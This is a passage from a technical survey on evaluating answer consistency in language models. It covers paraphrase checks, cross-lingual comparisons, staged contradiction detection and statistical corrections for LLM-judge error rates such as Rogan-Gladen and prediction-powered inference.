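Ten answers in four groups, two of which contain only one answer, give an estimate of 4 × 10 / 8 = 5 groups, so the model probably has one more kind of answer that it hasn't yet produced. The full method combines this estimate with one based on NLI scores, and it brought the entropy from ten samples closer to the value from 100. But if an NLI model wrongly puts an answer in a group of its own, that answer also counts as rare, so the correction can magnify the mistake.

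### Checking that the reworded questions are equivalent

If a reworded question accidentally changes a fact, the model should change its answer. An evaluator who doesn't check for this will count some correct responses as inconsistencies. The risk is serious in medicine, where an embedding model gives "has chest pain" and "denies chest pain" similar vectors.

Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, checked their rewordings before using them to test models. They took 200 multiple-choice medical questions, many of them describing a patient, and had GPT-4o-mini reword each one in ten ways, for example by expanding abbreviations or replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. A rewording passed if at least two of three NLI models assigned a probability of at least 0.85 to entailment in each direction between it and the original. Of the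 2,000 rewordings, 1,776 passed, and 1,761 of those remained after two LLM judges and a clinician reviewed them.

The clinician thus accepted 99% of the rewordings the NLI models had approved. This is only limited support for the NLI check. GPT-4o-mini had strict instructions to preserve every clinical fact, so there may have been few bad rewordings to catch. The clinician also didn't review the 224 rewordings that failed the check, and some of those may have been good. If the NLI models tend to reject rewordings that differ more from the original, the test becomes easier for the models being tested.

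Alkaeed and colleagues gave the remaining questions to 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Since each answer was a letter from A to E, comparing answers required no similarity metric. On average, a rewording changed a model's answer 7 to 17% of the time, depending on the model and the question set. For 15 to 37% of the questions, a model answered at least one version correctly and another incorrectly. Recasting the question was among the most disruptive changes, while expanding or shortening abbreviations had less effect. Medical training did not reliably make answers more consistent. Compressing the models to save memory made some less consistent. For example, Llama 3.1 changed 7% of its answers on one set when compressed, but 3% at full precision.

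*PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) used an LLM judge for the same purpose on questions about chest X-rays. The judge kept a rewording only if it would have the same yes-or-no answer as the original for every possible X-ray. It rejected 93% of the rewordings that used negation, which suggests that language models often change the meaning when they rephrase a question with "not". A second judge from another company agreed with 91.6% of a sample of the verdicts. Nine models changed their answers at rates from 3% to 37% on the 92,856 remaining rewordings.

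### Answers in different languages or for different audiences

A model may give a doctor and a teenager different amounts of detail without contradicting itself, but a two-way entailment test counts the missing detail as disagreement.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) looked for such omissions in the advice that six models gave about quitting smoking. The researchers invented 12 users who differed in stage of life and expertise, and recorded which of seven categories of facts each one received. Every model except GPT-5.5 gave fewer facts to users who described themselves as experts than to novices. A prompt designed to guarantee a minimum set of facts narrowed the gap in three of those five models. The expert users also differed from the novices in occupation and smoking history, so expertise may not be the whole cause. An evaluator needs a coverage score to detect these omissions,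 because a count of contradictions could be zero for all 12 users.

Comparing answers across languages adds the problem of translation. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) deals with this by asking for single facts, sampling each answer ten times at each of two randomness settings, and converting all the answers to English. It then measures the distance between the answer frequencies in two languages, which is zero when both languages produce the same answers equally often. Because each answer is a single fact, the answers rarely differ in how much detail they give. *Do LLMs Provide Consistent Answers to Health-Related Questions across Languages?* (Schlicht, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses longer answers in English, German, Turkish and Chinese, and splits them into parts so a language model can compare one part at a time.

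A model's answers can legitimately differ between languages. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) criticizes earlier studies for assuming that every difference is an error, since health systems and treatment customs vary between countries. If a German answer describes how to get a prescription in Germany and a Turkish answer describes how to get one in Turkey, they describe different procedures and can't contradict each other. *Discrepancy Detection at the Data Level* (2025) allows for this by giving its LLM judge four labels: contradiction, cultural discrepancy, no discrepancy and not enough information. A fifth label for answers that differ only in detail would make the scheme more useful for measuring factual conflict.

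### Models that repeat the same error

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time gets a perfect consistency score. Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy doesn't help with such errors, which can arise when the training data contains a common misconception. *Position*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that most methods of this kind only cluster a model's answers and so can create a false sense of safety.

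Raj and colleagues found almost no relation between consistency and accuracy in either of their studies. In the 2023 study, they also tried to make models more consistent by showing them several of their earlier answers and asking them to choose the best. The average entailment score for the later version of GPT-3 rose from 35.5 to 84.4, but two rough measures of accuracy barely changed, one falling from 42.1 to 41.0 and the other rising from 43.9 to 45.5. A developer who optimized for agreement alone could therefore get a model that gives the same wrong answers more consistently.

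A model can be consistent because it ignores the evidence. On one set of X-ray questions, Sadanandan and Behzadan found that MedGemma-27B changed its answer 9.4% of the time when a question was reworded, compared with 18.2% for the smaller MedGemma-4B. But when they replaced the X-ray with a blank grey image, the larger model still gave the same answer 85% of the time, compared with 66% for the smaller one. Much of its stability apparently came from guessing the likely answer from the question. An evaluator can run a similar test on text by removing the source document and counting how many answers stay the same.

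Asking a different model can expose some errors that a model repeats consistently. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* reports that when a model's answers all agree, other models disagree with it more often if the answer is wrong than if it is right. This won't catch an error that all the models share.

Even when disagreement predicts errors, it may only reflect how hard the question is. Pishehvar and colleagues found that semantic entropy identified a small model's mistakes on school mathematics problems with an AUROC of 0.871, much better than an estimate based on the number of steps in the solution. But on a set of artificial arithmetic problems, a rule that used only the number of digits and operations, and no model output, did as well as entropy.

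## Combining the instruments and correcting for their errors

An evaluator with a few pairs of short texts can give each pair to a good LLM judge and check the answers by hand. This becomes too expensive with thousands of texts, so the evaluator has to combine cheap instruments with more accurate ones. Any such combination makes mistakes, and its count of contradictions can be far from the true number. To correct the count, people have to label some of the texts.

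### A staged procedure

A reasonable procedure has five stages:

1. Use embedding similarity to pair passages on the same subject.
2. Split the passages into claims and match each claim with its counterpart in the other text.
3. Label each claim as same, contradicted, missing, added or reframed.
4. Require a quotation from both texts for every contradiction.
5. Send uncertain cases to people.

For the drug-trial report and a summary of it, the labels would work like this:

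| Label | Report | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Same | The drug cut deaths by 12%. | Mortality fell 12% with the drug. |
| Contradicted | The drug cut deaths by 12%. | The drug cut deaths by 21%. |
| Missing | Thirty patients had serious side effects. | – |
| Added | – | The trial ran for two years. |
| Reframed | The drug cut deaths by 12%. | The drug cut deaths by only 12%. |

The first stage matters most for large collections. In *CLASH*, Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026) searched a local government's staff policies for rules that contradict each other. The policies contained 1,755 clauses, which make more than 1.5 million pairs. Keeping only the 25 most similar clauses for each one left about 31,000 pairs. GPT-6 Sol cost about 0.4 cents per text on RAGTruth. At that price, checking every pair would cost about $6,300, and checking the 31,000 would cost about $130. Short clauses would cost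 less to check, but filtering would save the same proportion.

If the search misses a pair, later stages can't recover it. A clause such as "The supervisor shall approve all requests" doesn't show whether it concerns leave or purchasing, so its embedding may be far from that of a conflicting rule about leave. Sami and colleagues had a language model write a sentence of context for each clause and embedded the two together. This raised the share of known contradictions that the search found from 74% to 98%.

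Context also helps at the labelling stage, because policies often state a rule in one clause and an exception in the next. When the model that gave the final verdicts was also given the five clauses on each side, its false alarms fell from 29 to 5. The model should therefore also get the original passages, as well as the claims.

Labelling added claims separately from contradicted ones prevents the common error of penalizing an answer for correct information that the reference doesn't contain. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) examines answers that people judge against a short reference answer. Some labelling schemes make this error, and the choice of scheme changes both how often a judge agrees with people and which way it errs. The paper recommends counting information absent from the reference as an error only if it is false or contradicts the reference.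 *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026) describes a similar scheme, in which a judge labels medical claims as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. The judge then checks claims that the reference neither supports nor contradicts against 346,691 medical passages, and the study reports the contradiction rate.

"Reframed" claims belong in a separate count, not in the contradiction rate.

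The quotation rule makes verdicts easy to check. *AutoVerifier* (2026) describes a similar rule for technical documents, in which every claim has a link to its source text and a verdict of "supports", "contradicts" or "neutral". A judge can still wrongly decide that two genuine quotations conflict. Some contradictions involve several sentences, so the prompt should allow more than one quotation per text. Quotations also make the judge's answers longer and so more expensive.

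For the last stage, the evaluator needs a rule for which pairs count as uncertain. In *LegalWiz* (2025), an NLI model screens pairs of statements from synthetic legal documents. Pairs that it labels as contradictions, or labels with a confidence of 0.7 or less, go to a language model, and human annotators validate the likely contradictions. The annotators agreed on about 95% of pairs. Such a rule misses any contradiction that the NLI model confidently labels as entailment or neutral, so people should also check a random sample of the pairs that the system has cleared.

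Sami and colleagues' full system reached F1 scores between 0.84 and 0.92 on three collections, while NLI models and prompts containing the whole collection reached at most 0.34 in matched comparisons. But the researchers wrote the contradictions in two of the collections themselves, and planted contradictions may be easier to find than natural ones. In unaltered documents, the system led them to five genuine contradictions, three in a university's regulations and two in a federal agency's personnel policies.

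### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a detector flags 90% of contradictory pairs (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of the others (its specificity). An evaluator runs it on 1,000 pairs, of which 5% are contradictory.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Not contradictory | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms (32%) are correct. The raw rate of 14% is almost three times the true rate of 5% because pairs without a contradiction, which can cause false alarms, outnumber contradictions 19 to 1.

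A second check can remove many false alarms. If another detector with the same accuracy re-examined the 140 flagged pairs and made its mistakes independently, about 50 pairs would stay flagged, 81% of them correctly. Missed contradictions would rise from 5 to 9 or 10. In practice, two detectors often make the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

Real contradictions can be this rare. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) describes CLAIRE, a system that searches Wikipedia for evidence against a given statement. CLAIRE flagged 44 of 700 randomly chosen facts, and people confirmed 23 of these, so at least 3.3% of the facts contradicted something else in Wikipedia (99% confidence interval 1.6 to 5.0%). The true rate could be higher because CLAIRE may have missed some contradictions.

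CLAIRE was useful even though about half its alarms were false, because it showed people the evidence. In a small trial, eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with it than with their usual tools. A false alarm takes up a little of an editor's time, but it is counted as an error in any error rate that isn't corrected for false alarms.

### Recovering the true rate

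An evaluator who knows a detector's sensitivity and specificity can work backwards from the raw rate. If θ is the true share of contradictory pairs, the detector flags some of those pairs and, wrongly, some of the rest:

raw rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

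θ = (raw rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.14 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.04/0.80, or 5%.

The answer is very sensitive to the specificity. Here is the corrected rate if the raw rate is still 14% and the sensitivity 90%, but the evaluator assumes a different specificity:

| Assumed specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 86% | 0% |
| 88% | 2.6% |
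| 90% | 5.0% |
| 92% | 7.3% |
| 94% | 9.5% |

A two-point error changes the result by about half. Sensitivity matters much less when contradictions are rare. Assuming sensitivity is 80% instead of 90% would raise the corrected rate only to 5.7%.

Measuring specificity this precisely takes many labels. If people label 200 non-contradictory pairs and the detector clears 180 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its specificity is about 86% to 94%. The corrected rate could then be anywhere from 0 to 9.5%. People would have to label about 3,500 such pairs to narrow the interval to one percentage point either way.

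Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to LLM judges and give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both error rates. They also work out when the correction is better than having people label a random sample without the judge. By their formula, a judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity is worth using only if the true rate is between about 17% and 83%, even with unlimited automatic verdicts. At a true rate of 5%, the corrected estimate would have about three times the variance of an estimate from the same number of human labels alone. When contradictions are rare, the correction is therefore most useful if the evaluator already has good estimates of the error rates from earlier labelling and needs no new labels.

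### Why error rates don't transfer

Error rates from a published benchmark can be badly wrong for other texts, although using them would save the labelling. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and three versions of MiniCheck as faithfulness checkers on LLM-AggreFact, which they divided into 14 datasets.

The two best checkers, GPT-4 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck, had almost the same average balanced accuracy (76.2% and 77.4%) but often labeled different claims unsupported. To measure the overlap, Godbole and Jia divided the number of claims that both checkers labeled unsupported by the number that at least one did. The result was below 50% on five of the 14 datasets and below 65% on nine. On the expert answers in ExpertQA, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of supported claims and rejected 53% of unsupported ones, while MiniCheck's two rates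 were nearly reversed.

These differences distort estimated error rates. GPT-4 Turbo and a smaller MiniCheck model had the same balanced accuracy on a set of summaries of media interviews, but GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the room for improvement by 12.3 percentage points and the MiniCheck model overestimated it by 11.2. The errors grew to 18.3 and 21.2 points for whole summaries, which count as unfaithful if even one sentence is unsupported.

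The checkers also made mistakes when comparing systems. GPT-4 Turbo misjudged 26% of the pairs, and the larger MiniCheck model misjudged 20%. All the mistakes were about whether a difference was statistically significant, and no checker put a system significantly ahead of one that the human labels showed to be significantly better. On one set of news summaries, though, GPT-4 Turbo overestimated the room for improvement by 7.3 points for small models and 0.8 for large ones, which would exaggerate the benefit of using a larger model.

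Newer judges have the same problem. GPT-6 Sol and Perplexity's decision model were equally accurate on RAGTruth, but if 5% of summaries were faulty, judges with their error rates on that benchmark would flag 32% and 6% of summaries, respectively.

Godbole and Jia also tested the Rogan-Gladen formula, which they call "adjusted counts". They measured the larger MiniCheck model's error rates on one system's RAGTruth outputs and used those rates to correct the model's results for the other five systems. For comparison, they used the same labelled outputs to choose a cut-off at which the model found errors at the same rate as the human annotators. The table gives the average error in the estimated rate, in percentage points.

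| Texts | No correction | Rogan-Gladen | Tuned cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 |
| Summaries of recent news | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| Answers to search questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| Texts based on Yelp data | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 |

The correction made three of the four results worse, partly because good systems produce too few unsupported claims to measure how often the checker catches them. When the labelled outputs came from the system with the fewest errors, the average error on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries rose from 4.5 to 65.6 points. Tuning the cut-off worked much better, but it requires a checker that gives a numerical score.

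Borrowed error rates can even reverse a comparison. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts placed it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models widened this false gap to 33 points.

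The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Here it was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Dividing by a small number magnifies any mistake in the error rates. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid when the true rate changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. In Fiedler's results, those error rates differed even between two models answering the same questions, so an evaluator should measure them separately for each system.

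A few quick tests on the evaluator's own texts can rule out a bad detector before anyone labels a large sample. They include varying wording and meaning independently in a 2 × 2 design, pairing texts with the wrong source, and comparing documents with themselves. The test texts should come from the same writers or models as the texts under evaluation, because the repairs Frias tried did not transfer to another author's texts.

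The evaluator can also plant errors in accurate texts to produce plenty of contradictions for measuring sensitivity. Gharsallah and colleagues have released their program for doing this with any set of questions and reference answers. They note, however, that the makers of an earlier benchmark used only human-written errors because model-written ones were systematically different. Planted errors also can't be used to measure false alarms, so people still have to label real texts.

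### Correcting with a labelled sample

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the detector's rate without estimating its sensitivity and specificity. People label a random sample of the pairs. The evaluator subtracts the human rate from the detector's rate on that sample, then subtracts this difference from the detector's rate on the remaining pairs.

Suppose people label 200 of the 1,000 pairs and find 11 contradictions (5.5%). The detector flagged 30 of those 200 pairs (15%), so its rate was 9.5 points too high. If it flagged 14% of the other 800 pairs, the corrected rate is 14 − 9.5 = 4.5%. This is lower than the 5.5% from the human labels alone because the detector flagged a smaller share of the other pairs, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly more contradictions than the rest.

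With an inaccurate detector, this adjustment can add more noise than it removes. A refinement called PPI++ therefore gives the detector a weight λ:

estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (flag rate in the rest − flag rate in sample)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 the detector has no effect. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the λ that minimizes the variance. For the detector in the example, that λ is about 0.25, so the estimate is 5.5 + 0.25 × (14 − 15) = 5.25%. Ordinary PPI would give a less precise estimate here than the human labels alone.

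Chen and colleagues tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged three pairs of models, and the researchers used 10% of the human votes to correct the judges' verdicts. Intervals based on the raw verdicts were unreliable and in some cases never contained the true win rate. The 90% confidence intervals from PPI++ contained the true rate about as often as they should and were 0.27 to 0.30 wide. The Rogan-Gladen intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which is almost useless for a rate between 0 and 1.

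This result reflects well on PPI++ but not on the judges. Without any judge, the 41 to 49 human votes in each sample would have given an interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide by the usual formula. The judges added little because they were poor at predicting people's preferences, a different task from finding contradictions.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how much a judge adds. If people label m of N texts, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and theirs, the combined estimate is worth this many human labels:

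m / [1 − ρ² (1 − m/N)]

In Arawjo's simulations, a judge was worth using when its ρ² was at least about 0.4, and it added almost nothing below 0.2. The example detector, which is right 90% of the time, has a ρ² of 0.64 when half the pairs are contradictory. Combining it with 200 human labels would then be as informative as about 410 labels alone. When only 5% of pairs are contradictory, its ρ² is 0.25 and the same combination would be equivalent to about 250 labels, so the detector saves little labelling when contradictions are rare.

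Arawjo recommends correcting the results even when the judge agrees closely with people. Such a judge can still have a small, consistent bias, such as a preference for longer answers, and with enough texts that bias looks like a real difference between systems. In the simulations with rating scales, raw scores produced false findings most often when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect. The evaluator should also use separate texts to improve the judge's prompt, because a prompt tuned on the labelled sample will appear more accurate than it is.

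PPI requires a random sample. If the evaluator filled the sample with interesting cases, so that 20% of its pairs were contradictory, the detector would overstate the sample's contradiction rate by only 6 points. PPI would subtract those 6 points from the raw 14% and give 8% instead of 5%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 5%, as long as the detector was equally accurate on both sets.

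The sample also has to be large enough to contain some contradictions. Arawjo suggests at least 30 labels for each system, but if the true contradiction rate is 5%, a random sample of 30 has a 21% chance of containing none.

When contradictions are rare, sampling the flagged and cleared pairs separately is more efficient. In the example, people could check all 140 flagged pairs and a random 200 of the 860 cleared ones. If they confirmed 45 of the flagged pairs and found one contradiction among the 200, they would estimate about 4.3 contradictions among all the cleared pairs and 49.3 in total, or 4.9%. The standard error would be about 0.4 percentage points, compared with about 1 point if people labelled 340 pairs drawn at random from the whole set. The evaluator would also have a list of confirmed contradictions to correct.
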